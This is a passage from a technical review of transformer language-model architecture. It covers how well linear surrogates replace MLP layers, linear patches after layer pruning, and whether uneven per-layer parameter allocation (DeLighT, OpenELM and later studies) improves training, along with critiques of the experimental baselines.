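| Pythia-160M, layer 0 | 92% | 52 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 1 | 45% | 63 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 86% | 12 |
| llama-160m, layer 0 | 96% | 76 |
| llama-160m, layer 3 | 98% | 40 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 56% | 8.8 |

In llama-160m, the surrogate for layer 3 fits almost perfectly but does over four times as much damage as the poor surrogate for layer 10. This is partly because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and partly because a few huge coordinates can dominate the variance. In layer 2 of GPT-2, the surrogate explains 99.6 percent of the total variance, but only 16 percent of the variance in the median output coordinate. Nearly all the variance lies along one direction, and the layer's output along that direction is linear in its input.

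Layers can also rank differently by the share of their output that a surrogate explains than by the amount it misses. In GPT-2's smallest version, Whipp found that the share explained was lowest in layer 8, at 22 percent, and was 71 percent in the last layer. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) found that the average length of what the surrogate missed in the same model grew from 8 in layer 1 to 44 in layer 11. Both results can be right if the last layer's output is much larger. The increase in perplexity is a better guide to where capacity should go, because it at least reflects how much worse the model's predictions become.

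GPT-2 may be unusually linear. In *TinyLlama*, a newer 1.1-billion-parameter model with gated MLPs, Whipp's surrogates explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variance in the two layers tested, and swapping one in raised perplexity by 15 to 26 percent. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that a linear map left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained in BERT, an older language-understanding model. The choice of text matters less. When Whipp refitted the surrogates on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the profile across layers correlated at 0.95 or more with the one from Wikipedia.

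A slightly richer formula doesn't seem to recover what the linear map misses. Whipp added a rank-16 quadratic term to each surrogate, and the variance explained typically rose by less than one percentage point. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, report that quadratic approximations explained over 95 percent of the variance in the outputs of their trained networks. The results need not conflict, since a rank-16 term can express only a small part of what a full quadratic can.

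### Choosing between the MLP and its surrogate for each token

A layer with a low average cost may still need its MLP badly for a few tokens. Balogh computed, for every token, the loss with the surrogate minus the loss with the MLP:

$$\delta = L_{\text{lin}} - L_{\text{full}}.$$

In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median $\delta$ was 0.003 nats, which is next to nothing, but the 95th percentile was 0.45. If a model could recognize the few expensive tokens, it could use the cheap surrogate for the rest. Balogh therefore trained a gate, a small classifier that reads the MLP's input and picks a path:

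$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} Wx + b & \text{if } g(x) > 0.5\\ \text{MLP}(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + c)}}.$$

This gate has $d+1$ parameters (1,025 in GPT-2 Medium), and larger gates brought no consistent benefit. The training labels marked the half of the tokens with lower $\delta$ as safe for the surrogate and the other half as needing the MLP.

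The gates are poor classifiers by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.54 to 0.61. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen safe token above a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing gives 0.5. Yet in GPT-2 the gates sent 25 to 56 percent of tokens through the surrogate while reducing performance by less than 1 percent.

The skewed distribution of $\delta$ explains most of this. Because $\delta$ is close to zero for most tokens, most mistakes do little harm, and a gate only has to avoid some of the tokens with a large $\delta$. The labels also make the AUC misleadingly low. They split tokens at the median of 0.003, so a token with a $\delta$ of 0.002 counts as safe and one with 0.004 as unsafe. No gate could tell these two tokens apart, and there is no reason it should.

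Another explanation, less favorable to the gate, is that the linear surrogates did little harm to begin with. If linearizing a layer for all tokens makes the model 2 percent worse, linearizing it for a random 40 percent of tokens should make it about 0.8 percent worse. A fair test therefore compares the gate with random routing of the same share of tokens. The table makes this comparison for layer 0, using Balogh's figures for the best gate and assuming that the losses of individual tokens add up.

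| Model | All tokens linear | Share routed to surrogate | Expected cost of random routing | Cost with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 1.77% | 53.5% | 0.9% | 0.43% |
| Pythia-160M | 16.9% | 18.0% | 2.9% | 1.57% |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5% | 34.9% | 3.2% | 1.29% |
| Pythia-1B | 27.1% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.13% |

The gates pass the test. They roughly halve the performance loss in two models and reduce it much further in Pythia-1B, although the Pythia-1B gate used the surrogate for only one token in twelve.

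Across layers 1 to 23 of GPT-2 Medium, the gates routed an average of 40 percent of tokens to the surrogate. Balogh estimates that this would save about 21 percent of the model's computation, but the summary of the combined gates doesn't give the perplexity with all 23 active. When tested one at a time, four of the gated layers gave slightly lower perplexity than the originals, and Balogh concludes that these MLPs were overfitting. The largest improvement was 0.10 percent, measured on 12,000 tokens with the best of four gate designs, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

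Whether a token needs the MLP depends largely on context. The gates at first seemed to separate function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Balogh then listed 221 tokens that had needed the nonlinearity of layer 12 in one set of Wikipedia articles and measured them again elsewhere. Their original scores had a correlation of 0.04 with their scores in other Wikipedia articles and −0.06 with their scores in fiction. Some of this instability is expected, because a token needed only ten appearances to get on the list and a few extreme values can dominate so small a sample. Still, a fixed list of tokens that can skip the MLP clearly wouldn't work.

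The MLP in the last layer of GPT-2 Small matters more for some tokens than for others. Balogh found seven hidden units in it that are active for most tokens. Zeroing the MLP's output raised perplexity by 10 percent when all seven were active and by 43 percent when none were. The same pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium or Large.

This matters for allocating capacity. If 5 percent of tokens need a layer's full MLP and nobody can predict which ones, a small average loss in performance from simplifying the MLP is a much better reason to skip the full computation on the other 95 percent than to build a narrower MLP, which would have to handle the difficult tokens as well.

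### Why whole layers look linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, make a claim that sounds similar but concerns something else. They compared the residual stream before and after a whole layer. With $X$ and $Y$ as the two sets of vectors, centered and scaled to total length 1, their linearity score is

$$1 - \min_A \lVert XA - Y\rVert^2.$$

The score was close to 1 in every model tested, with a reported typical value of 0.99. But each layer only adds to the stream, so its output contains its input, and a layer can score high even if what it adds is highly nonlinear. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 that no linear map can predict at all. A map that just copies the input then misses 1 part in 101 of the output's squared length, so the layer scores 0.99.

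Razzhigaev and colleagues recognize that the input carried in the residual stream raises their linearity score. They found that the layers' updates were short compared with the stream, and that the score fell considerably when they subtracted the input before computing it. The headline score of 0.99 is therefore not evidence that MLPs are nearly linear. Balogh's surrogates don't have this problem, because they have to reproduce the MLP's own output.

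In their training experiments, fine-tuning on specific tasks made the updates more linear in every model they tried. They also trained two small models with an extra penalty that pushed the vectors of neighbouring layers to point in similar directions. Oddly, this made the layers less linear, and the larger model's average score on a set of language-understanding tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the model compensates for having less room to change the stream by making its changes more nonlinear. The amount of nonlinearity a layer uses depends on how the model was trained, as does the model's use of depth.

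### Linear maps in place of removed layers

Several groups have used fitted linear maps to repair models after layer pruning. Their results show how much of the damage from deleting layers a linear map can undo.

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, remove $n$ consecutive layers, chosen by cosine distance, and adjust the last layer below the gap. In that layer, let $a_\ell$ be the stream after attention and $m_\ell$ the MLP's output. They fit a matrix $T$ so that

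$$a_\ell + T\,m_\ell \approx x_{\ell+n},$$

where $x_{\ell+n}$ is the stream that used to come out of the last removed layer. The MLP already ends in a matrix, so they multiply $T$ into it and the repaired model needs no extra parameters.

Deleting a quarter of Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity on LAMBADA, a set of fiction passages, from 3.1 to 2,217. With the fitted map, perplexity was 15.9. The map undid three-quarters of the increase in loss, but the loss was still 1.6 nats higher than before pruning. Average accuracy on six tests was 70 percent for the original model, 58 after deletion and 63 with the map. With half of the model removed, accuracy fell to 39 percent even with the map, compared with 30 for plain deletion.

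A good part of what a linear patch repairs after layers are deleted is a mismatch in scale rather than lost computation. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the layer above the gap receives a smaller residual stream than it did in the original model. Removing nine of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers raised perplexity on web text from 7.0 to 36.1. Multiplying each coordinate of the stream by a constant that restored its original average size lowered perplexity to 22.8, undoing 28 percent of the rise in loss. A full matrix, briefly trained to imitate the original model's predictions, undid 62 percent. Deletion tests without such a correction therefore exaggerate how much the removed layers computed.

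The third comparison separates attention from whole layers. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) replaced parts of Mistral-7B with least-squares linear maps and compared the result with removing parts. The unmodified model averaged 70.2 on eight tests.

| Parts affected | Removed | Replaced by linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whole layers | 65.5 | 66.1 |
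| 8 whole layers | 56.2 | 59.4 |
| 12 whole layers | 37.3 | 49.4 |
| 8 attention parts | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| 12 attention parts | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| 16 attention parts | 52.9 | 58.8 |

The two methods choose their layers by different scores, so not all of the difference comes from the maps. The maps help little when few parts are removed. Removing four whole layers lost 4.7 points, and linear maps recovered only 0.6 of them. If those layers had been nearly linear, the maps should have recovered most of the loss.

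Unlike attention, a linear map applied to each token separately can't move information between tokens, as *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) notes of its own replacements for attention. Mistral-7B kept its full score with eight such maps in place of attention, so attention in those layers was moving little information that the tests required. This agrees with the earlier removal experiments, in which attention in the upper layers was the easiest to do without.

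These repairs are a harsher test than Balogh's, because a single map has to replace several layers, including their attention. Replacing several MLPs at once, each with its own surrogate, also does more damage than the separate replacements combined. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of the 12 middle MLPs (layers 4 to 15) raised perplexity by at most 2.5 percent, which would compound to at most 34 percent over all 12. Replacing all 12 together raised it by 246 percent. As with layer deletion, testing layers one at a time understates what a group of them contributes.

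### Should the first and last layers be wider?

Balogh proposes keeping the MLPs of the first and last layers at the usual size or doubling them, while shrinking the middle ones to about a quarter or making them linear. For GPT-2 Medium, the proposal is to make the MLPs in layers 4 to 18 linear and move the saved parameters to layers 0 to 3 and 19 to 23. Each linear MLP would free about 7.3 million parameters, or 110 million for all 15. Dividing these among the other nine layers would widen their MLPs from 4,096 hidden units to about 10,000. Balogh expects this extreme narrow-middle profile to match or beat the original.

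The main evidence comes from fine-tuning. Balogh replaced the MLPs of GPT-2 Medium with frozen surrogates one by one, from the center outward, and trained the rest of the model for 50 steps on Wikipedia text after each replacement.

| MLPs replaced | Perplexity | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.17 | |
| 1 | 24.79 | −8.8% |
| 2 | 24.65 | −9.3% |
| 4 | 25.97 | −4.4% |
| 5 | 27.17 | 0.0% |
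| 6 | 28.47 | +4.8% |
| 8 | 32.78 | +20.6% |
| 12 | 46.71 | +71.9% |

Balogh concludes that five layers can be made linear without hurting performance and that the central MLPs were "actively harmful". The table can't establish either claim, because the original model in the first row wasn't fine-tuned. GPT-2's training data contained no Wikipedia, so any training on Wikipedia text lowers its perplexity there. The first replacement may have looked beneficial only because the model was also trained for 50 steps.

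A larger experiment included the missing control, an ordinary GPT-2 Medium with the same training budget. Balogh replaced the MLPs of layers 10 to 13 with linear surrogates, which raised perplexity from 22.98 to 27.09, and trained the rest of the model on up to 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. After 2,000 steps, perplexity was 20.64. From there, Balogh trained one version for longer. In another, Balogh restored the original MLPs alongside the surrogates and trained only the gates that mixed their outputs. The table's perplexities for the control and the fully linear version are calculated from the percentages.

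| Version | Perplexity | Change from original | Loss relative to control (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (control) | 19.58 | −14.8% | |
| Layers 10 to 13 fully linear | 19.88 | −13.5% | +0.015 |
| Layers 10 to 13 gated | 19.00 | −17.3% | −0.030 |

Fine-tuning therefore accounts for most of the 17.3 percent. The gated model's perplexity is 3 percent lower than the control's, and the fully linear model's is 1.5 percent higher. If the central MLPs had been harmful, the model without them should have had the lowest perplexity.

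Even the gain of 0.03 nats is hard to interpret. Balogh reports one figure per version and no spread between runs. The gated model is also larger than the control, because it keeps its four full MLPs and adds about 4.5 million parameters in the form of four surrogates and their gates. The gates account for 262,000 of these, about 64 times as many as the simple gates described earlier. A fairer control would have added the same number of parameters to the same layers, without a linear path. The experiment suggests that a mixture of an MLP and a linear map can work slightly better than the MLP alone. Every layer in the winning model kept its original width, and none of the other versions had a widened layer.

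The fully linear version is the more interesting one for the proposal, even though it did worse than the control. It had 29 million fewer parameters, about 8 percent of the model, and its loss was only 0.015 nats higher. The proposal would work if adding those parameters elsewhere lowered the loss by more than 0.015 nats. That seems plausible, but nobody tested it.

Results were worse on text other than Wikipedia. After 2,000 steps, LAMBADA perplexity was 39 percent above the original in the fully linear model and 20 percent above it in the gated one. Balogh attributes this to specialization from fine-tuning on Wikipedia and calls it unrelated to linearization. But the swap had already raised LAMBADA perplexity by 37 percent before any fine-tuning, while raising Wikipedia perplexity by only 18 percent. The surrogates were fitted to 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia and evidently work less well on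 fiction. The control has no LAMBADA result, so the share of the increase due to fine-tuning is unknown. Balogh ran these experiments only on GPT-2 Medium, and GPT-2 is the family whose MLPs are easiest to linearize.

Whipp's fine-tuning results, however, show that the nonlinearity an MLP uses now can be a poor measure of how useful its capacity is during training. Replacing the layer 1 MLP of GPT-2 with a linear surrogate raised perplexity by only about 1 percent. Whipp then trained the surrogate for 200 steps on Wikipedia text with the rest of the model frozen, and gave the original MLP the same training in a separate copy. Perplexity fell from 64.3 to 57.3 with the surrogate and to 43.6 with the MLP, so the gap in loss grew from about 0.01 nats to 0.27. The MLP had been almost linear, yet it learned far more than the surrogate did. It has eight times as many parameters, which probably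 accounts for much of the difference. In Balogh's experiment the gap stayed small because the rest of the model was free to compensate.

Like the removal tests, linearization also measures the total value of a layer's nonlinearity, not how much the model would gain from more of it. In GPT-2 Medium, removing the nonlinearity raises the loss by 0.116 nats at layer 23 and by 0.016 at layer 8, which makes layer 8 a poor candidate for widening but doesn't make layer 23 a good one. Similarly, the sixfold rise in perplexity at layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B shows that a linear map is inadequate there, but not that the existing MLP is too small. Only training models with different widths can show whether a layer would benefit from a larger MLP. Wu and colleagues trained models with narrow middle layers from scratch, but they varied the width of whole layers, not just of the MLPs.

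## Do models train better when deeper layers get more parameters?

Pruning tests suggest that later layers, apart from the last, could be smaller, but the best-known models built with unequal layers, DeLighT (2020) and Apple's OpenELM (2024), make each layer larger than the one below. Both matched or outperformed uniform models with more parameters, but they also differed from those models in many other ways. In 2025, two researchers tested the allocation on its own at a small scale.

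### DeLighT

In *DeLighT*, Mehta, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2020) point out that doubling the layer width of an English–Romanian translation model roughly quadruples its parameters but raises its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, only from 34.28 to 34.35. They suspected that enlarging all layers equally makes many of the new parameters redundant. They also note that convolutional networks, which process images, are narrower near the input and wider near the output.

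A DeLighT layer begins with a stack of linear maps that first widen each token's vector and then narrow it. Each map works on separate groups of coordinates, which saves parameters. The rest of the layer is a very small MLP and an attention part with one head. (Attention usually has several heads, which run in parallel with their own queries, keys and values.) In a model with $B$ layers, counting from 0, layer $b$ has $N^b$ maps and widens the vector by a factor of $w^b$:

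$$N^b = N_{\min} + (N_{\max} - N_{\min})\,\frac{b}{B-1}, \qquad w^b = w + \frac{N_{\max} - N_{\min}}{N_{\min}} \cdot \frac{b}{B-1}.$$

With $N_{\min} = 4$, $N_{\max} = 8$ and $w = 2$, the first layer has four maps and doubles the vector's width, while the last has eight and triples it.

On English–French translation, DeLighT scored 39.6 BLEU with 37 million parameters, and an ordinary transformer scored 39.2 with 67 million. This is weak evidence about allocation because DeLighT also changes the inside of every layer. The paper's smaller experiments on Wikipedia text are more useful because they compare DeLighT models with one another.

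| Profile | Maps per layer | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 | 16.6 million | 48.58 |
| Late-heavy | 4 to 8 | 16.7 million | 46.30 |
| Uniform, wider maps | 8 | 22.1 million | 45.10 |
| Late-heavy | 4 to 12 | 21.0 million | 41.18 |
| Early-heavy | 12 to 4 | 21.0 million | 43.10 |

The models in the last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they have the same parameter count, computation and depth. Reversing the late-heavy profile raised the loss by 0.05 nats. At the smaller size, the late-heavy model also had a loss 0.05 nats lower than the uniform model, but it used fewer and wider maps.

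The larger uniform model is a poor baseline. Even the early-heavy model beat it by 0.05 nats with fewer parameters, so something other than large later layers must have helped. Depth is the most likely explanation, because both unequal models pass each token through 158 learned maps in sequence and the uniform one through 115. Mehta and colleagues also report only one result per design, with no run-to-run variation, and most of the capacity they moved was in maps before attention that ordinary transformers don't have.

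### OpenELM's rule

Sachin Mehta, the first author of *DeLighT*, then led the OpenELM project at Apple, which applied the idea to a more standard transformer. Two multipliers rise linearly from the first layer to the last. In a model with $L$ layers, counting from 0, layer $\ell$ has

$$\alpha_\ell = \alpha_{\min} + (\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\,\frac{\ell}{L-1}, \qquad \beta_\ell = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,\frac{\ell}{L-1}.$$

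The multiplier $\alpha_\ell$ sets the number of attention heads, $\alpha_\ell\, d / d_h$, where $d_h$ is the size of one head. The multiplier $\beta_\ell$ sets the MLP width, $\beta_\ell\, d$. In all four OpenELM models, from 270 million to 3 billion parameters, $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 in the first layer to 1 in the last, and $\beta$ rises from 0.5 to 4.

The 1.1-billion-parameter model has 28 layers, a layer width of 2048 and heads of size 64. Layer 9 is a third of the way from the first layer to the last, so $\alpha_9 = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \tfrac{9}{27} = 0.667$ and $\beta_9 = 0.5 + 3.5 \cdot \tfrac{9}{27} = 1.667$. The rule gives this layer 21.3 heads and 3,413 hidden units. The number of heads must be a multiple of four because every four queries share one key and one value. A fine-tuned copy of the model on Hugging Face has 20 heads in this layer.

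| Layer | Heads | MLP width | Attention parameters | MLP parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1,024 | 5.2 million | 6.3 million |
| 9 | 20 | about 3,400 | 6.6 million | about 21 million |
| 27 | 32 | 8,192 | 10.5 million | 50.3 million |

The last layer has more than five times as many parameters as the first, and nearly 90% of the difference is in the MLP. In the smallest OpenELM model, rounding makes the size of attention vary even less across layers. The rule gives the first layer 10 heads and the last layer 20, but in Apple's configuration file on Hugging Face, the first layer has 12 heads and there are only three different head counts across the 16 layers.

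Mehta and colleagues did not train a uniform baseline for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. Such a baseline would have 28 layers, each with 24 heads and 4,608 hidden units.

### The comparison with OLMo

Instead, they compared OpenELM with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table combines their figures with the design that *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. The score is an average over five tests.

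| | OpenELM | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.08 billion | 1.18 billion |
| Layers | 28, unequal | 16, equal |
| Training tokens | 1.5 trillion | 3.0 trillion |
| Training data | RefinedWeb, the Pile, parts of RedPajama and Dolma | Dolma |
| Tokenizer | Llama's | adapted from GPT-NeoX |
| Normalization | RMSNorm | layer norm with no learned weights |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
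| Average score | 45.93 | 43.57 |

OpenELM scored 2.36 points higher with half the training tokens. Mehta and colleagues credit layer-wise scaling with improving accuracy, but OpenELM also had different data, a learning rate six times as high and almost twice as many layers, and any of these could explain some or all of the lead. Its score also comes from averaging the weights of five late checkpoints, and this average did as well as the final checkpoint or slightly better.

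OpenELM's use of half as much training data as OLMo is not good evidence for unequal layers either. MobiLlama, which has 1.26 billion parameters and no layer-wise scaling, matched OLMo with even less data than OpenELM used, scoring 43.55 in the same comparison after 1.3 trillion tokens. It is also uncertain how much less data OpenELM used than OLMo, because Groeneveld and colleagues list 2 trillion training tokens for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, not 3 trillion, though they may be describing an earlier version.

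The largest part of OpenELM's lead, 4.0 points, comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Better models don't reliably score higher on this test. OpenELM's own score, for example, fell from 40.2 at 450 million parameters to 35.0 at 3 billion. Without TruthfulQA, OpenELM still leads OLMo by an average of 1.9 points, so it seems to be the better model, but it's unclear how much of that lead comes from its unequal layers.

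### Four profiles on one budget

Baroian and Notebomer tested this question in *Crown, Frame, Reverse*. They started from a 12-layer OLMo 2 design with about 180 million parameters and trained every model on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. Twelve layers seemed too few for layer size to change smoothly, so they also built an 18-layer uniform model on the same budget and tested most of their profiles at that depth.

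The late-heavy profile follows OpenELM's rule. A second version of it also keeps the first layer at full size. The early-heavy profile, taken from the pruning literature, shrinks with depth but keeps the last layer at full size. The middle-heavy profile keeps both the first and last layers at full size. In the table, the MLP multiplier is the MLP width divided by the layer width, before any enlargement of the first or last layer. The last column gives the difference in loss from the 18-layer uniform model.

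| Profile | Layers | MLP multiplier | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12 | 4.0 | 181.1 | 4.962 | −0.085 |
| Late-heavy | 12 | 2.0 to 5.3 | 178.8 | 4.984 | −0.080 |
| Uniform | 18 | 2.5 | 183.5 | 5.400 | |
| Late-heavy | 18 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 179.7 | 5.093 | −0.059 |
| Late-heavy, large first layer | 18 | 0.5 to 4.0 | 179.4 | 5.205 | −0.037 |
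| Early-heavy | 18 | 4.0 to 0.5 | 179.4 | 5.087 | −0.060 |
| Middle-heavy | 18 | 0.5 to 3.8 to 0.5 | 181.9 | 5.057 | −0.066 |

All four 18-layer models with unequal layers beat the uniform one, which had slightly more parameters than any of them. Baroian and Notebomer conclude that "the presence of heterogeneity, not its exact shape, matters".

The gap to the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance. Baroian and Notebomer trained the 18-layer uniform model five times, and its perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.06. The late-heavy model with a large first layer is 3.3 standard deviations below the baseline, and the other three unequal models are more than 5 below. If the baseline's perplexity of 5.400 is the mean of the five runs and the unequal models vary as much as the uniform one, a gap as large as the smallest would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, and each of the others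 less than 1 percent. But each unequal model was trained only once, so its variation is unknown, and the researchers acknowledge that it might be larger.

### Good profiles or a bad baseline?

The best model in the study has 12 equal layers. It beat every 18-layer model and trained about 18 percent faster than the 18-layer uniform model. The 12-layer late-heavy model trained about 5 percent slower than the 12-layer uniform model, and its perplexity was 0.02 points worse, which is well within the noise.

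The 18-layer baseline therefore looks badly shaped. To fit six more layers into the budget, Baroian and Notebomer cut the MLP multiplier in every layer from 4.0 to 2.5 and the attention multiplier from 1 to 0.75. The smaller attention multiplier would leave 9 of the original 12 heads, but 9 isn't a multiple of four, and the parameter count fits a model with 8. This change of shape raised the loss by 0.085 nats. The unequal profiles then reversed 44 to 78 percent of that increase.

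So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. If a model has too many thin layers, making some of them thicker at the expense of others helps. That could matter when a designer needs a deep model for another reason. The experiment doesn't show that unequal layers improve a model whose depth and width already suit its budget, and the only test of that, at 12 layers, found no benefit.

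Baroian and Notebomer think the 12-layer result arose because the jumps in size between neighbouring layers were too abrupt, and they expect larger gains in deeper models, where the change can be smoother. Their own results don't fit this explanation well. In the 12-layer late-heavy model, the MLP multiplier rises by 0.3 per layer. In the 18-layer middle-heavy model, it changes by about 0.4 per layer, with much bigger jumps at the large first and last layers, yet that model had the lowest perplexity of the 18-layer group. Differences in attention size may explain the result better. The attention multiplier rises from 0.5 to 2 in the 12-layer model but only to 1 in the 18-layer models, so the two depths did not test the same profile.

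There may be a simpler explanation: the four profiles all helped mainly because they have a larger last layer, and the profile of the other 17 layers made little difference. In all four, the last layer has an MLP multiplier of 3.8 or 4.0 and a full set of heads, whereas the last layer of the 18-layer baseline has a multiplier of only 2.5. In removal tests on trained models, the last layer's MLP mattered far more than those just below it. The good results of both 12-layer models also fit this explanation, since their last layers have multipliers of 4.0 and 5.3. An 18-layer model with 17 equal layers and a large last layer would test the idea, but the study didn't include one.

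### Does the direction matter?

The study trained each profile only once, so it can't establish that the profile's shape hardly matters. If each run's perplexity has a standard deviation of 0.06 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.08. Two profiles could therefore differ by 0.17 points, or about 0.03 nats, without the difference being distinguishable from noise. That is half of most profiles' gain over the baseline. The late-heavy model with a large first layer may also have been unlucky, because its perplexity jumped shortly before training ended. Two other models had similar jumps earlier and recovered.

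The early-heavy and late-heavy 18-layer models finished 0.001 nats apart, whereas in DeLighT the choice between early-heavy and late-heavy made a difference of 0.05. The two results are compatible, given the noise and the different architectures. The early-heavy model also has a large last layer, so it is not a close opposite of the late-heavy one. Bayat and colleagues later found a clear difference between the two directions when they varied only MLP width.

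The perplexities are also all suspiciously low. A perplexity of 5 would be remarkable for a model this small after so little training. Baroian and Notebomer note that other papers report 10 to 15 for models at least ten times larger, trained on far more text. They checked the data, found nothing wrong, and suggest that the training and test text may be too alike because both come from the same source. If so, the ranking of the models could still hold, since they all used the same data, but the size of the gains might not carry over to other text.

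The study also doesn't settle what OpenELM gained from layer-wise scaling. Baroian and Notebomer conclude that layer-wise scaling alone can't match a uniform model trained on twice as many tokens, and that OpenELM's advantage must come from combining it with other parts of the design. Gains of 0.04 to 0.07 nats over a weak baseline make a doubling of data efficiency look doubtful. However, they never trained a uniform model on 10 billion tokens, so they couldn't compare these gains with the gain from doubling the data.

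All the OpenELM-style models change attention and MLPs together, so even a reliable gain would not show which of the two needed the extra capacity. A better test would start from a uniform model with a good depth, change only the MLPs, and train each allocation several times, as Mudarisov and colleagues later did with three to five paired seeds.

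## Where do MLP parameters help most when training from scratch?

Two groups have trained models from scratch with MLPs that vary in size across layers and attention that stays the same, and they reached different conclusions. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (Ikeda, Yano and colleagues, 2025) found that MLP parameters help most in the middle of a model. Bayat and colleagues found that they help most near the input, and that putting extra parameters in the middle makes a model worse than a uniform one.

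### Removing some MLPs and enlarging the rest

Ikeda and colleagues removed the MLP from some layers of Llama-style models, leaving only attention, and widened the remaining MLPs until the model had as many parameters as its uniform baseline. The layers with MLPs formed one consecutive block at the input end ("first"), in the center ("middle") or at the output end ("final"). The block covered 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the layers, so each baseline had 15 unequal versions.

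The smallest baseline has 12 layers, a layer width of 1280 and an MLP width of 4480. With 70 percent of the layers in the block, eight layers have MLPs of about 6,700 hidden units and four have none. With 30 percent, three layers have about 17,900 units each. With 10 percent, one layer has all of the model's almost 54,000 MLP units.

They trained all 15 versions of three baselines: 285 million parameters in 12 layers, 570 million in 24 layers, and 570 million in 40 narrower layers. Each model saw about 20 tokens of educational web text per parameter. The results are percentages relative to the baseline:

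$$\text{RI} = \pm\,\frac{m - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{base}}} \times 100,$$

where $m$ is the model's score on a test and the sign makes a positive number an improvement. A 1 percent improvement is often tiny. The 12-layer baseline scored 30.8 on HellaSwag, so 1 percent of that is 0.3 points.

Concentrating the MLPs in 10 to 30 percent of the layers hurt in almost every case. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 1.6 to 19 percent, or 0.02 to 0.17 nats. A model with only a few MLPs has fewer nonlinear steps in sequence, and Ikeda and colleagues suggest that extra width can't make up for that. The versions with MLPs in 70 or 90 percent of the layers did best. The table gives the top five versions for each baseline, with their average improvement across six tests.

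| Rank | 285M, 12 layers | 570M, 24 layers | 570M, 40 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Final 90%: +4.72 | Middle 70%: +1.81 | First 90%: +3.41 |
| 2 | Middle 90%: +4.35 | Final 90%: +1.34 | Middle 70%: +3.36 |
| 3 | Middle 70%: +3.78 | Middle 50%: +0.70 | Middle 90%: +2.62 |
| 4 | Final 70%: +1.94 | Middle 90%: +0.26 | First 70%: +2.35 |
| 5 | Middle 50%: +1.37 | Final 70%: +0.12 | First 50%: +2.15 |

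Middle 70% is the only version that ranks in the top three every time. It has no MLPs in roughly the first and last 15 percent of layers. That includes the last layer, whose MLP mattered a lot in the removal tests on trained models.

The best position for MLPs also seems to move towards the input as models get deeper. In the 12-layer models, removing the MLPs from the first two layers lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 3.5 percent, while removing them from the last two raised it by 1.3 percent. In the 40-layer models, three of the five best versions had their MLPs near the input. Ikeda and colleagues suggest that by the middle layers of a deep model, attention has mixed the tokens so many times that the result is harder for MLPs to process.

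The shift might also be due to a change in learning rate. The loss of some 40-layer models spiked at the original learning rate, so Ikeda and colleagues cut the rate to a third for all the 40-layer models. The 40-layer baseline then did much worse than the 24-layer baseline with the same number of parameters. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, was 75.0, compared with 41.9. Depth, layer width and learning rate all changed together, so any of them could have moved the best position.

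### The result at 1.2 billion parameters

Ikeda and colleagues then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline with 40 layers and three versions with MLPs in 70 percent of the layers. The table shows the percentage improvement on each test. ZsRE consists of factual questions.

| Test | First 70% | Middle 70% | Final 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | +0.30 | +1.09 | −1.71 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | −0.30 | +6.47 | +1.55 |
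| LAMBADA accuracy | +2.21 | +2.89 | +0.74 |
| ARC-Easy | +1.89 | +1.55 | −0.54 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.60 | −3.60 | +3.90 |
| WinoGrande | +0.61 | −1.83 | −1.22 |
| PIQA | +0.71 | +1.27 | +0.64 |
| HellaSwag | −0.64 | +0.72 | −1.25 |
| zsRE | +2.04 | +3.06 | +2.55 |
| Average | +0.69 | +1.29 | +0.52 |

The middle placement has the best average only because of its LAMBADA perplexity. Without that number, its average falls to 0.64 percent, below the first placement's, which rises to 0.82 percent. The average also counts LAMBADA twice, as perplexity and as accuracy. On WikiText, where small differences are easier to measure, the middle placement gained 0.011 nats and the final placement lost 0.017.

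The 1.29 percent gain also did not recur when Ikeda and colleagues retrained the same designs. For these runs, which they report in an appendix, they used more text and kept the learning rate constant for most of training before lowering it quickly at the end. The table shows the average improvement.

| Model | Training tokens | First 70% | Middle 70% | Final 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285M, 12 layers | 8.8 billion | −1.08 | +3.48 | +3.23 |
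| 285M, 12 layers | 17.6 billion | −0.99 | +3.12 | +3.14 |
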